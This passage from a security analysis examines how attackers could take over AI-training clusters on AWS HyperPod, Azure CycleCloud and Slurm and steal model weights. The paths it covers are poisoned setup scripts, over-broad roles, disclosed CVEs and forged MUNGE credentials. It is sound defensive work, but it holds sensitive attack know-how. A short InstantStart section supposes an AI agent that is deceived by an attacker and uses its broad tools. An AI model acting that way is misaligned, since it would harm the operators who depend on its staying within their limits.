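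Anyone with write access to the storage folder that holds these files can control new nodes without breaking into Slurm, HyperPod or any running node. An intruder could alter one script and wait for HyperPod to replace a machine, which would probably happen within a day at the failure rate of the Llama 3 run. The new node would run the intruder's code with administrator rights, and it would often have the checkpoint storage mounted.

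In May 2026 AWS introduced a way to build Slurm clusters without the scripts. The machine image now includes the container software and the configuration for Slurm's accounting, login keys and home directories (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports AMI-based node lifecycle configuration for Slurm clusters*, 2026). Two months later, AWS extended this to continuous provisioning, a mode in which HyperPod adds nodes as machines become available (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports AMI-based node lifecycle configuration for Slurm clusters*, 2026).

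Image-based setup stops an intruder from taking over nodes through the script folder, but it makes the customer depend more on AWS's process for building images. Checking the setup steps inside an image also takes more work than checking the old scripts, which a security team could read line by line and keep as its own approved copies. For most customers this is a good trade, since a badly protected storage folder is more likely than a compromised AWS build system. The customer loses the benefit by adding an extension script, because HyperPod still fetches that script from S3.

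On Kubernetes clusters, a custom image can do most of the same work. However, AWS's example request still specifies a setup script in S3, "on_create_noop.sh" (a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing). An intruder who replaced even this file could run code on every new node, so a customer who follows the example should protect it.

### What control of the health agent would give

On an EKS cluster, the health-monitoring agent runs as a pod on each node. Customers install it from a software package that AWS publishes in a public code repository, according to AWS's *Additional Information*, a supplement to its HyperPod tutorial. They can therefore inspect the package first. The agent reads system logs and queries the chips, so it probably has more access to the node than an ordinary training container. A malicious version could use that access to spy on the node or disrupt its work.

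An intruder could also misuse the replacement process without tampering with the agent. AWS lets administrators replace a node by editing its health label in Kubernetes, and an intruder with permission to edit labels could do the same. The intruder could stop a training run by marking many nodes as faulty. Replacing even one node could destroy evidence of a break-in, because investigators might lose the contents of the old machine's memory and disk.

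HyperPod sends the faults it detects to the customer's log service, so a security team can look for node replacements that have no recorded fault. This check is not conclusive, because the standard permissions for HyperPod nodes let each node write to the logs of every HyperPod cluster in the account. An intruder with one node's credentials could log a false fault to explain a replacement, but could not use those permissions to delete earlier entries.

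### What each identity may do

AWS publishes example or standard permissions for the people and programs that use HyperPod. The differences between them are large.

| Identity | Who holds it | Main published permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster creation | Customer's senior administrators | Create cloud identities and set their permissions; read and write files in all S3 storage; change networks and access to Kubernetes |
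| Running a Slurm cluster | Customer's cluster administrators | Create, change, update and delete HyperPod clusters |
| Research | Customer's scientists | Open remote sessions on machines that Systems Manager can reach |
| Service role | HyperPod | Read descriptions of EKS clusters; write logs |
| Node role | Every node in a group | Write logs and metrics; read S3 storage whose name begins with "sagemaker-"; connect to Systems Manager |
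| Node role, additions for EKS | Every node in a group | Manage network cards; download container images; optionally, obtain cloud credentials for pods |

The permissions for creating a cluster are the most dangerous because they let the holder create identities and set their permissions, which is usually enough to take over the whole account. AWS's example also lets the holder read files in all of the customer's S3 storage, unless a separate rule blocks it, so the holder could steal a model without taking over the account. A developer should use this identity only for building clusters, since administrators can run an existing Slurm cluster with far fewer permissions.

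Researchers can reach the nodes through Systems Manager, AWS's remote administration service, whose software comes installed in the HyperPod image. Remote sessions use an outgoing connection that each node opens to the service. Remote login is a normal way to work on HyperPod, though Auto Mode nodes do not accept it.

AWS's example policy for researchers doesn't limit these sessions to one cluster. If a customer copies it unchanged, an intruder with one researcher's credentials could try to open a session on any node, including the Slurm controller's machine. An administrator can turn on Run As, which starts each session under a chosen user account on the node. The node's file permissions then restrict what the intruder can read, unless the intruder gains administrator rights.

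The service role, by contrast, has few permissions. Its published policy allows HyperPod only to read descriptions of EKS clusters in the same account and to write logs. By default, only HyperPod can use the role, and customers cannot change its permissions. A thief could use its credentials to learn how the EKS clusters were configured and to write false log entries, but not to read a checkpoint.

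HyperPod can do much more than this short list suggests. AWS says the role supports replacing nodes and restarting jobs, but the policy includes neither action. HyperPod probably needs no permission from the customer to replace nodes because they are in AWS's account. To restart jobs, it needs rights inside Kubernetes, which a cloud policy would not show. It may get these rights through the EKS cluster's access list, since administrators who set up HyperPod need permission to create entries there. To learn what HyperPod can do, a customer would need to examine both that list and the service role.

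The nodes' own role matters most to an intruder who has already broken into a node. AWS gives nodes access to storage buckets whose names begin with "sagemaker-" so that they can fetch setup scripts. This access covers everything in those buckets, so a team that keeps checkpoints in one of them exposes those checkpoints to every node. The access is limited to buckets in the customer's own account, so nodes cannot fetch scripts from a stranger's account by mistake.

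On EKS, the extra permissions could also let the intruder download the company's container images, which may contain its training code. Customers often give the same role access to training data and checkpoints. AWS lets customers assign a separate role to each group of nodes, so they can withhold checkpoint access from nodes that don't need it, such as those where researchers log in.

### Storage mounts and copies in memory

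The customer usually keeps checkpoints in S3 or in FSx for Lustre, AWS's fast shared file system. Both are in the customer's account, and the customer decides which nodes can use them. An intruder with administrator rights on one of those nodes can read any storage mounted on that node.

HyperPod can also attach extra disks to running Kubernetes nodes. The program that does this needs a cloud identity with permission to attach and detach disks. The example in AWS's *HyperPod enhances ML infrastructure with security and storage* grants this permission for every HyperPod cluster. An intruder who stole the identity might move a disk that held a checkpoint to a node they controlled.

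Another option, managed tiered checkpointing, keeps some checkpoint data in the nodes' main memory. An intruder on a node could therefore gain access to at least part of the recent weights, even if the permanent storage were well protected.

### Customer-managed disk keys

HyperPod encrypts the disks attached to its nodes. Until August 2025 it did so only with keys that AWS owned. Since then, customers have been able to use their own keys for the system disk, a second disk or both (AWS, *SageMaker HyperPod now supports customer managed KMS keys for EBS volumes*, 2025).

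The nodes are in AWS's account and the key is in the customer's, so HyperPod needs permission to use the key. It gets this through a grant, a permission attached to a key that lets another identity use it for specified operations. According to AWS (2026), the customer allows the nodes' role to create grants, and HyperPod uses them when it adds nodes or updates their software. The key service can then unlock a new node's disk without the customer's approval each time.

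Revoking one grant may not be enough to withdraw this permission. If several groups of nodes share a key, HyperPod can continue to add and update nodes in one group with a grant made for another, so AWS strongly recommends a separate key for each group. A customer who suspects an intrusion can also disable the key or revoke all its grants.

Disk keys work only with continuous provisioning, which was limited to EKS clusters when AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports continuous provisioning for enhanced cluster operations* (2025) announced it. Slurm customers therefore could not use disk keys at first. A customer cannot change the key for an existing group of nodes and must create a new group instead.

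AWS's example policies also contain a weakness. The policy attached to the key allows the nodes' role to create grants only through SageMaker and only for an AWS service. But permissions for the key can also come from the account's identity policies, and the example identity policy allows the role to create grants on any key without those conditions. A customer who copied both examples might therefore allow an intruder on a node to grant an outsider the use of the company's keys, though the intruder would still need access to the encrypted data. The customer can close this gap by naming the specific key in the identity policy and repeating the conditions there.

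Even with correct policies, disk keys protect data mainly from someone who obtains a disk or a copy of it. They do not stop an intruder on a running node from reading the data, because the node has already unlocked its disk. Checkpoints in S3 or FSx need separate keys.

### InstantStart and AI agents as operators

AWS also lets AI coding assistants create and manage HyperPod clusters, through tools it announced in November 2025 (*Manage Amazon SageMaker HyperPod clusters*, 2025). The tools are read-only by default, so a user must enable changes before an assistant can make any.

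In September 2026, AWS introduced InstantStart, open-source software that the customer runs in its own account and controls through a web page or an AI agent. A user can ask for a new cluster in one sentence. AWS's *Run agent-driven Amazon SageMaker HyperPod operations with InstantStart* describes how the agent then creates an EKS cluster, installs the necessary software, adds HyperPod nodes and connects the storage. The agent has 38 tools for this and other work, such as starting jobs and downloading models.

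InstantStart runs with the AWS and Kubernetes credentials of the user who starts it, and can do whatever those credentials permit. AWS recommends giving it only the rights it needs, but these are still broad because it creates networks, clusters and cloud identities.

Written instructions tell the agent to ask the user to choose settings such as the type and location of the machines and, during fault diagnosis, to wait for approval before changing anything. These rules should prevent many expensive mistakes, but they do not secure the system against an attacker. AWS acknowledges that the actual boundaries are the permissions in AWS and Kubernetes, the network controls and the checks in InstantStart's own code. An agent that misunderstood its instructions or was deceived by an attacker could still use any tool those boundaries allowed. An attacker who broke into InstantStart's container could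 take the credentials and bypass the tools.

The default installation makes such a break-in easier because its network rules let anyone on the internet reach the web page's port. AWS says it did this for convenience and tells customers to restrict access before any serious use.

InstantStart also shares a storage folder between its development environment and the training pods. When a researcher edits a training script there, the next job uses the new version. An intruder with access to the folder could change the script too, and the next job would run the intruder's code with the job's normal access to data and checkpoints.

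### Disclosed flaws and outside review

AWS does not appear to have disclosed a security flaw in HyperPod itself, but its 2026 bulletins describe flaws in the SageMaker Python SDK, a set of programming tools for the wider SageMaker service. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) reported two problems in how the SDK checks model files for tampering.

AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) describes a flaw that is more relevant to a shared training environment. The tools stored a secret key in the description of a data-processing pipeline, where anyone allowed to view the description could read it. An attacker inside the account could use the key to forge a task and run code in another user's pipeline, so a permission that seemed to allow only viewing could lead to control of someone else's work. This is a reason to be careful with even HyperPod's read-only permissions, although it does not show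 that HyperPod has a similar flaw.

The lack of known HyperPod flaws is only weak evidence that the service is secure, because a provider can fix a flaw in its own systems without any action by customers and may never announce it.

There appears to be no public outside review of HyperPod comparable to NCC Group's study of EKS, and that study's findings do not apply to HyperPod's separate system for creating and replacing nodes. Nitro probably protects the memory of HyperPod nodes as it does for AWS's other virtual machines. But customers cannot learn from public, independent sources whether HyperPod's operators could run a command on a node, or how many employees would have to approve a change to the base image.

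## Azure CycleCloud: cluster software holding cloud credentials

AWS keeps HyperPod's nodes in its own account and runs the service that replaces them. With Azure CycleCloud, the nodes are in the customer's Azure subscription (roughly equivalent to an AWS account), and the customer runs the software that manages them. CycleCloud is a web application that the customer installs on a Linux machine, either in Azure or on its own premises. It needs a cloud identity with broad permissions to create and manage clusters, so an intruder who takes over the machine could control every cluster it manages.

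### How far "provider-operated" fits

CycleCloud uses a template to build a cluster, including the nodes and file systems, around Slurm or another scheduler the customer chooses. It is not itself a scheduler, according to Microsoft, but it adds and removes nodes as the job queue grows and shrinks. Microsoft designed it for traditional supercomputing but now also promotes it for AI. *Azure CycleCloud 8.8 and CCWS 1.2 at SC25 and Ignite* (anhoward, 2025), a company blog post, called it the backbone for orchestrating both kinds of work.

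CycleCloud is better described as "provider-supplied" than "provider-operated". Microsoft licenses the software as part of an Azure subscription, for use only with Azure, but the customer's administrators run it. A break-in at one installation would expose only that customer's clusters.

Microsoft still influences what the nodes run, because CycleCloud includes internal setup files that run on every node by default and automatically copies them to the customer's storage. If an attacker corrupted a CycleCloud release, malicious code could reach new nodes without the customer approving each file. RAND's category of supply chain attacks fits CycleCloud well, although it is an awkward fit for a control plane that the provider runs.

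### The identity that creates the machines

The customer can give CycleCloud either a service principal or a managed identity. A service principal has a password or certificate that someone has to store. With a managed identity, Azure supplies temporary credentials to the machine, so there is no permanent password to steal. Microsoft generally recommends a managed identity, but an intruder who controls the CycleCloud machine can also request the temporary credentials.

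Microsoft's *Using Managed Identities* describes the simplest setup, which gives CycleCloud the Contributor role over the whole subscription and a second role for reading and writing stored files. The guide says Contributor is more powerful than CycleCloud needs and offers a custom role as an alternative. But Microsoft tells customers in a troubleshooting article that they must assign Contributor.

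Even the custom role would give an intruder a lot of power:

| Permission in the custom role | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|
| All actions on virtual machines | Create or delete machines, and run commands on them |
| All actions on disks | Copy or delete a node's disk |
| List the keys of storage accounts | Open any of those accounts that accept keys |
| Read, write and delete stored files | Read checkpoints or alter setup scripts |
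| Assign managed identities to machines | Give a machine an identity that can read checkpoints |
| Create and change role assignments | Grant itself further rights |

The last permission makes the custom role more dangerous than Contributor in one respect, because an intruder could use it to become an owner of the subscription. Contributor cannot grant rights to anyone. Microsoft lets customers remove the permission if they do not use CycleCloud to assign identities to nodes, but advises against it because future versions will need to assign identities.

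A customer can also limit the role to one resource group, a named set of resources within the subscription. This gives the most protection if the checkpoints are in a storage account outside the group, though an intruder might still reach them through a node that has access.

HyperPod's service role has far fewer permissions than CycleCloud, but customers can't see from that role everything HyperPod can do. CycleCloud works in the customer's subscription, so the customer can inspect and revoke its cloud permissions.

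### How stored files become commands on nodes

CycleCloud keeps its setup files in a locker, a storage container in the customer's Azure account with a credential for opening it. Microsoft's *Projects* explains how customers group these files into projects, with separate scripts for different types of node. A new node goes through these steps:

1. CycleCloud asks Azure for a virtual machine with a particular image.
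2. As the machine starts, it downloads and installs Jetpack, CycleCloud's node agent, from the customer's storage account (Microsoft).
3. Jetpack downloads the project files and a set of configuration recipes, which CycleCloud has already copied to the customer's storage (Microsoft).
4. Jetpack applies the recipes and runs the scripts in order of their file names. They install the scheduler's software and mount the file systems.

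The scripts run as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine. An intruder who can write to the locker, the storage that holds these scripts, can therefore run commands on new nodes without breaking into CycleCloud, much like an intruder with access to HyperPod's script folder. The locker also holds the installer for Jetpack, CycleCloud's agent. A customer can preinstall Jetpack in the machine image, but the nodes will still fetch their scripts from the locker.

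Jetpack normally runs each script once per node, so a malicious change would mainly affect new machines, but a cluster that grows and shrinks with its job queue starts new machines often. The customer might also miss a substituted program file, because a file that a user adds to the locker takes priority over a project's file of the same name and leaves the original intact.

Nodes used to access the locker with temporary tokens that CycleCloud derived from the storage account's main key. They can now use a managed identity, a change Microsoft highlights in its version 8.8 release notes. Microsoft recommends giving the nodes' identity read access only, so that an intruder on one node can see the setup files but not change them. An intruder on the CycleCloud machine could still change them, because CycleCloud needs write access.

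### The three remote code execution flaws of 2024

In August, September and November 2024, Microsoft disclosed three flaws in CycleCloud that allowed remote code execution, the ability to run commands on machines the attacker does not control. Each flaw let an attacker with a limited account gain root access on any cluster the installation managed.

The August flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-38195, exposed the storage credentials. According to GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2024-38195* (2024), a database copy of Microsoft's advisory, an attacker with permission to run commands on the CycleCloud installation could obtain them by sending a request. The attacker could then upload malicious scripts, which the nodes would run as root.

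Microsoft's *CVE-2024-43469 Azure CycleCloud Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* explains that the September flaw let someone with basic user permissions gain root access by sending requests that changed a cluster's configuration. In some cases the attacker could also obtain an administrator's credentials. The attack did not require uploading anything to storage.

GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2024-43602* (2024) records that Microsoft gave the same explanation for the November flaw, CVE-2024-43602. Microsoft rated this flaw 9.9 out of 10 for severity, compared with 8.8 for September's. The base scores differ only because Microsoft judged that November's flaw could cause damage beyond the flawed component.

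The security firm Tenable gives a different account of the November flaw. Its *Security Updates for Azure CycleCloud (November 2024)* (2024) attributes the flaw to exposed storage credentials, but its *Security Updates for Azure CycleCloud (August 2024)* (2024) uses the same sentence for the August flaw. Microsoft mentions storage credentials only in its August advisory, so Tenable probably copied the sentence from its own August notice.

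An intruder could get the basic account by stealing a researcher's password. Even if that researcher used only a small test cluster, the intruder could use the September or November flaw to reach the company's main training cluster if the same installation managed both. With root access there, the intruder could read any mounted checkpoints and, on a Slurm cluster, the key that the nodes share.

Microsoft released each fix before it published the flaw:

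| Flaw | Severity | Fixed in | Fix released | Flaw published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-38195 | 7.8 | 8.6.3 | 18 July 2024 | 13 August 2024 |
| CVE-2024-43469 | 8.8 | 8.6.4 | 30 August 2024 | 10 September 2024 |
| CVE-2024-43602 | 9.9 | 8.6.5 | 24 October 2024 | 12 November 2024 |

Customers who updated immediately were protected for 11 to 26 days before Microsoft publicly described the flaw. A skilled attacker could have used that time to compare the old and new versions and work out what had changed.

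Microsoft knew of no attacks using any of the three flaws when it published them, and Tenable listed no known exploits for the November flaw. This is limited reassurance because customers run CycleCloud themselves, and Microsoft may not see an attack unless a customer reports it.

### Flaws and product changes since 2024

CycleCloud has changed considerably since version 8.6.5. Microsoft released version 8.7 in December 2024, 8.8 a year later, and 8.9.2 by August 2026. Microsoft appears to have disclosed no CycleCloud flaws in 2025, but it disclosed at least five between July and September 2026.

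In the most severe of the five flaws, from July, CycleCloud performed a critical function without authenticating the caller, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-57969* (2026), an entry in a security firm's database. The other July flaw, described in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-58279* (2026), was less serious, but demonstration attack code exists for it. In August, Microsoft disclosed another missing permission check, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-70340* (2026) rates at 8.1.

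The remaining two flaws could expose credentials. Microsoft described one in August in *CVE-2026-65806 Azure CycleCloud Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-77909* (2026) covers the other, from September.

| Flaw | Severity | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-57969 | 8.8 | Read and change data, disrupt the service | 8.9.1 |
| CVE-2026-58279 | 6.5 | Change data | 8.9.1 |
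| CVE-2026-70340 | 8.1 | Change data, disrupt the service | 8.9.1 |
| CVE-2026-65806 | 6.5 | Obtain credentials | 8.9.2 |
| CVE-2026-77909 | 7.7 | Obtain credentials | Fix available; entry names 8.9.2 |

Microsoft did not classify any of these as remote code execution, but the August 2024 flaw shows how stolen credentials can lead to it. The public descriptions do not identify the credentials, so it is unclear whether they would give access to a locker. Microsoft reported no attacks using the five flaws when it disclosed them. As of 28 November 2026, the vulnerability tracker OffSeq had no evidence of attacks using CVE-2026-57969 or CVE-2026-58279.

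All five flaws required an account with limited permissions, as the 2024 flaws did. This suggests that the separation between ordinary users and administrators is CycleCloud's main weakness. Microsoft warns customers in its security guide, *Azure CycleCloud*, not to share an installation between groups that do not trust each other, because its permission controls may not keep them apart. A developer could apply this advice internally by giving its most valuable training cluster a separate installation with very few users.

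Newer versions of CycleCloud also support confidential computing on nodes, according to Microsoft's *Azure CycleCloud Documentation*. Confidential computing does not protect against an intruder in CycleCloud, because setup scripts from CycleCloud would run inside the protected machine.

### Who has to install the fixes

Microsoft's advisories for the three remote code execution flaws of 2024 carry the note "Customer Action: Required", so the customer has to notice each advisory and install the new version. With EKS, by contrast, AWS patches the control plane.

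Microsoft works the same way with services it runs. Its record for a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-35435 (GCVE-0-2026-35435)*, is labelled "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning only the provider runs the software. ThreatCluster's *Multiple CVEs Disclosed in Azure Services* (2026) covers September's CycleCloud flaw alongside one in Azure OpenAI that Microsoft had already fixed without any action by users.

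Customers patch their own CycleCloud installations, but the words "Azure" and "Cloud" in its name make it easy to mistake for a service that Microsoft maintains. On one page, OffSeq correctly tells customers to upgrade to 8.9.1 but also publishes AI-generated advice that wrongly describes CycleCloud as a cloud service that Microsoft patches on its own servers. A customer who followed only that advice could leave its installation open to attack.

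Microsoft also makes the customer's administrators responsible for securing the installation and managing networks and secrets. By default, CycleCloud uses an unencrypted web connection, and Microsoft strongly recommends adding encryption and keeping the server off the public internet. Microsoft (2023) has warned more generally that customers can grant overly broad permissions that an attacker could abuse, and the simplest setup in its own CycleCloud guide grants such permissions.

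Installing the fix after an intruder has used a flaw does not cancel stolen storage keys or remove malicious scripts from the locker. The customer would also have to replace the keys, check the stored files and rebuild any node that might have run them.

When a provider runs the software, it can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but the flaw may expose all of them until it does. CycleCloud customers patch their own servers, so those who are slow to patch may stay vulnerable for months, but they can isolate or shut down a suspect server without waiting for Microsoft. The Slurm controller runs on a different machine, so a training job could probably continue while the CycleCloud server was offline, though CycleCloud could not add or replace nodes.

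## Slurm: one shared key for a whole cluster

HyperPod and CycleCloud can both build Slurm clusters. Every machine in such a cluster has a copy of the same secret key and uses it to authenticate requests. An intruder with that key can act as any user on any machine in the cluster without breaking into the provider's cluster tools.

### How Slurm identifies users

Most Slurm clusters authenticate users with MUNGE, a separate open-source program. MUNGE runs on the Slurm controller's machine, on the machines where researchers log in and on every node. The *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, tells administrators to make sure all nodes have the same key.

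Lazard (2026), in *Pwning Supercomputers*, describes how a cluster handles a researcher's job. In outline:

1. The researcher logs in and enters a Slurm command.
2. The command asks the local copy of MUNGE for a credential. This contains the researcher's user and group numbers, the time and sometimes other data.
3. MUNGE adds an authentication code, which it calculates from the credential's contents and the secret key. Nobody without the key can feasibly work out the right code for different contents.
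4. The controller receives the request and returns a list of available nodes.
5. The command contacts slurmd, Slurm's program on each of those nodes. With the help of the node's own copy of MUNGE, slurmd checks who is asking and then starts the job as that researcher.

This is fast and needs no passwords, which suits a cluster of thousands of machines. But the same key creates and checks the codes, so any machine that can check a credential can also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because a machine can check them without the private key that creates them.

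Slurm can use public keys for part of its authentication. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* describes an option in which a company's login system signs a token and Slurm checks it with a public key. However, the token authenticates only the user's request to Slurm. After that, Slurm uses either MUNGE or its own built-in system, both of which rely on a shared key.

### What the key gives an intruder

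Slurmd normally runs as root because it has to start jobs as any user. If an intruder sends it a forged credential with another researcher's user ID, slurmd runs the intruder's program as that researcher. Lazard notes that the intruder can send this request directly to slurmd on any node. The job might then be missing from the controller's records, just as a command sent directly to a kubelet is missing from the Kubernetes audit log.

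Anyone who holds the key effectively has root on the whole cluster. The most secure configurations make slurmd refuse jobs from root, but an intruder with the key can still impersonate an administrator and use that person's right to run commands as root.

An intruder may be able to steal a model's checkpoints without root access by impersonating the researcher who owns the training run. The file permissions that protect checkpoints often depend on the same user and group IDs that a MUNGE credential contains.

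An intruder with root on one node can also read the key there and then take over the others. Lazard explains that operators accept this risk because the nodes are almost identical, so a method that gives root on one would normally work on all of them. That reasoning is weaker for an AI developer whose cluster includes both closely guarded training nodes and machines where researchers try out new code. If both kinds of machine share a key, the training nodes are only as secure as the least secure research machine.

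The intruder also needs a network connection to the cluster's Slurm programs. A firewall that blocks outside traffic to them would make a stolen key useless outside the cluster, but someone who already has an account on the cluster could still use it.

Some supercomputing centres have looked for stronger separation outside Slurm. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, tested Kubernetes on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. They reserved a group of nodes to keep Slurm users' jobs off them, and built two services there, one for sensitive medical data and one for hosting AI models. They still expect Slurm to schedule the largest tenants.

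Slurm also helps control the high-speed network on machines like Isambard-AI. According to Watson and colleagues, a privileged service on each node, such as a Slurm plugin, sets which users can communicate over which part of the network. An intruder with root could probably change those settings and weaken the separation between jobs.

### The MUNGE flaw of February 2026

In January 2026, during a routine five-day test of a customer's supercomputer, the security firm Lexfo found a flaw that had been in MUNGE's code for about 20 years. The tester used an automated tool to send MUNGE large numbers of altered messages, and several crashes followed within 15 minutes.

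MUNGE failed to check the length of one part of a message, so an oversized value could overwrite nearby memory. A user with an ordinary account on a node could use this to make MUNGE reveal the key material that protects its credentials. NIST's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that an attacker could then impersonate any user, including root.

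The flaw affects versions 0.5 to 0.5.17 and is fixed in version 0.5.18. *CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, 2026), the announcement by MUNGE's maintainer, gives a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. SUSE's *Security update for munge* (2026) lists the ratings behind that score. The score is lower because the attack is difficult and requires a local account, but higher because the attack could cause damage beyond MUNGE.

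The severity score of 7.7 probably understates the danger to a Slurm cluster. In *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, Wickberg (2026), the head of Slurm's development, told administrators to treat the flaw as a local-root exploit, which lets an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. Because the machines share a key, that control would extend to the whole cluster.

As with the CycleCloud flaws, a researcher's stolen password would have given an attacker the necessary account. A malicious software library might also have given its author enough access, if a researcher's job loaded the library on a node and could contact MUNGE there.

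Dunlap knew of no real attacks when the fix came out. Lexfo published a working demonstration, but it succeeds only against a newly started copy of MUNGE and crashes it afterwards. Lazard expected that a version for a busy server would take a lot of work. The need for a newly started copy is less of an obstacle in cloud clusters, which start new nodes often. The crash could help defenders notice an attack, so any unexplained failure of MUNGE on an unpatched machine is worth investigating.

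Patching was quick and easy for most sites. Dunlap sent Lexfo a fix to review three days after receiving the report and released it on 10 February. SUSE, which sells a version of Linux, issued its own update the next day. Several administrators wrote on Slurm's mailing list that they had updated running clusters without disturbing any jobs.

### Replacing a key that may have leaked

As with CycleCloud, a stolen key still works after a site installs the update. Dunlap therefore advised sites to schedule maintenance and create new keys after patching. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, gave the same advice as a precaution.

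Wickberg disagreed and did not recommend replacing the MUNGE key at sites that patched promptly, because Slurm has no safe way to do so while a cluster is operating. Wickberg added that sites that suspected a theft might want to replace it. OSG explains that administrators have to stop MUNGE on every machine to replace the key, which affects any running job that needs to prove its identity.

Wickberg's advice makes sense for a university cluster with hundreds of users and no sign of an attack, but Dunlap's is better for a cluster that holds valuable weights. The flaw had existed for two decades, and prompt patching cannot undo a theft that happened before the announcement. A developer can also reduce the work lost by saving a checkpoint just before the shutdown.

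If an intruder has used the key, the developer must rebuild any suspect node before replacing the key, because anyone who still has root on that node could read the new key as soon as it arrives.

### Slurm's built-in alternative

Since version 23.11, Slurm has been able to create and check credentials with its own system, auth/slurm, instead of MUNGE. The February flaw did not affect clusters that used auth/slurm, but Wickberg advised against switching to it as a quick fix because administrators cannot safely change the authentication system while jobs are running.

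SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* says administrators must let running jobs finish, or stop them, and then shut down all of Slurm's programs before making the change. Otherwise, new requests could use one system while programs already running were still set up for the other. On a large training cluster, that would be far more disruptive than updating MUNGE.

With auth/slurm, a cluster no longer depends on MUNGE's code, but every machine in it still needs the same secret key. Anyone who steals that key can forge credentials.

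Its main advantage is that keys are easier to replace. Since version 24.05, a cluster can keep several keys in one file, each with a name and an optional expiry date. An administrator can add a new key, make it the default and have Slurm reload its settings, without restarting the whole cluster at once. After a suspected theft, the administrator should also remove the old key immediately, since machines may keep accepting it until it expires.

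Some products built on Slurm require downtime to replace the key. Canonical's *Manage Slurm*, a guide to the software company's own Slurm product, warns that the length of this downtime varies with the number of nodes.

### Who holds the key in managed Slurm

Cloud providers differ in how they divide the work of running Slurm with their customers. AWS Parallel Computing Service (PCS) is a managed Slurm service, while AWS ParallelCluster is a tool customers use to build and run their own Slurm clusters. CoreWeave, an AI-focused cloud company, offers SUNK, which runs Slurm inside Kubernetes. CoreWeave's *About SUNK* describes two modes, Standard and Self-Service.

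| Product | Who runs the Slurm controller | Who or what can read the key | Effect of the MUNGE flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS PCS | AWS, in its own account | The controller, root on any node, and anyone the customer allows to read the stored copy | Apparently none |
| AWS ParallelCluster | Customer | Root on the controller's machine or any node | Fixed in version 3.14.2 |
| SUNK Standard | Customer | Root in the MUNGE container, and holders of cluster administrator rights | Exposed until MUNGE is up to date |
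| SUNK Self-Service | CoreWeave | As in Standard, plus any CoreWeave software with equivalent rights | Exposed until MUNGE is up to date |

PCS divides a cluster much as EKS does. AWS runs the controller in its own account and connects it to the nodes in the customer's account. An attacker who took over the controller could therefore start jobs on those nodes. NCC Group's review of EKS did not cover PCS.

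AWS creates the key, which it calls the cluster secret, and stores it in Secrets Manager, its service for passwords and keys. PCS copies the key to each node when the node starts. The customer can restrict who reads the copy in Secrets Manager and check CloudTrail for requests to read it. Neither measure would stop or reveal an intruder who read the copy on a node.

The file and program names in AWS's instructions for replacing the key match those of Slurm's built-in authentication, so the MUNGE flaw should not have affected PCS. But AWS also uses the key to sign tokens for Slurm's web interface, through which other programs can submit and manage jobs. An intruder who stole the key could therefore forge requests there too.

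Until October 2025, PCS customers could replace the key only by building a new cluster. AWS (2025) then let them replace it on an existing one. The customer must first stop all jobs and remove every node by setting the size of each node group to zero, then ask Secrets Manager for a new key. Replacing the key takes a few minutes, but the customer then has to start all the nodes again. A customer without reserved machines might have trouble getting enough of them back.

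AWS lets customers schedule key replacements, but customers still have to shut down the nodes each time. This gives developers a reason to put off replacing keys, a basic precaution. Slurm supports several keys, so a full shutdown is not always necessary, though AWS says shutting down prevents conflicts between old and new keys.

AWS and the customer also share the work of updating software. To move a PCS cluster to a new major version of Slurm, the customer prepares new machine images for the nodes and asks AWS to update the controller. If a future flaw affected slurmd, the customer would probably have to replace the nodes' images before the cluster was safe.

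ParallelCluster customers use MUNGE, so the February flaw affected them. AWS released ParallelCluster 3.14.2, which replaced MUNGE 0.5.16 with the fixed version. Since these customers run their own clusters, they had to install the fix themselves.

In SUNK's Standard mode, the customer runs Slurm and decides when to upgrade. In Self-Service mode, which CoreWeave recommends for new clusters on its Kubernetes service, CoreWeave creates and operates the Slurm cluster. CoreWeave publishes the Slurm images, and only Standard customers can substitute their own.

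SUNK runs MUNGE in a separate container. CoreWeave's list of SUNK settings does not specify where the key is stored, but the container must be able to read it. Someone with Kubernetes cluster administrator rights could therefore enter the container and copy the key. An intruder can also reach the key from a node that Slurm manages.

Moving from Slurm to Kubernetes is harder for an intruder than the reverse, because the pods that run Slurm jobs do not receive Kubernetes credentials by default. However, slurmd's container has several powerful Linux permissions by default, which could help an intruder break out of it.

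An intruder with the right Kubernetes permissions could also attack without the key. SUNK uses Kubernetes to store the scripts that prepare a node for each job. Altering them would work much like altering HyperPod's or CycleCloud's setup scripts, except that the changes would also reach nodes already running.

CoreWeave's release notes describe several recent protections. SUNK 8.1 made the controller run without root privileges, gave each job its own temporary folders, and stopped jobs from seeing each other's processes. CoreWeave's support staff can enter a customer's Kubernetes environment only with the customer's approval, which expires after eight hours, and the customer can audit each session. This is a useful limit on staff access, but the software that operates Self-Service clusters presumably has standing access, as the automated services behind EKS do.

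Other products that combine Slurm with Kubernetes raise the same concern. Alibaba Cloud tells customers to put the MUNGE key in a Kubernetes secret, where anyone with cluster administrator rights can read it. Nebius's Soperator also runs Slurm inside Kubernetes, so its customers should find out who has those rights as well as who has root in Slurm. Google's Cluster Toolkit instead builds Slurm clusters in the customer's own cloud project, so the customer has to protect the controller and the key.

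### NVIDIA's purchase of SchedMD

NVIDIA now owns SchedMD. It announced the purchase on 15 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025). Wickberg's message about the MUNGE flaw, sent less than two months later, carried an NVIDIA job title.

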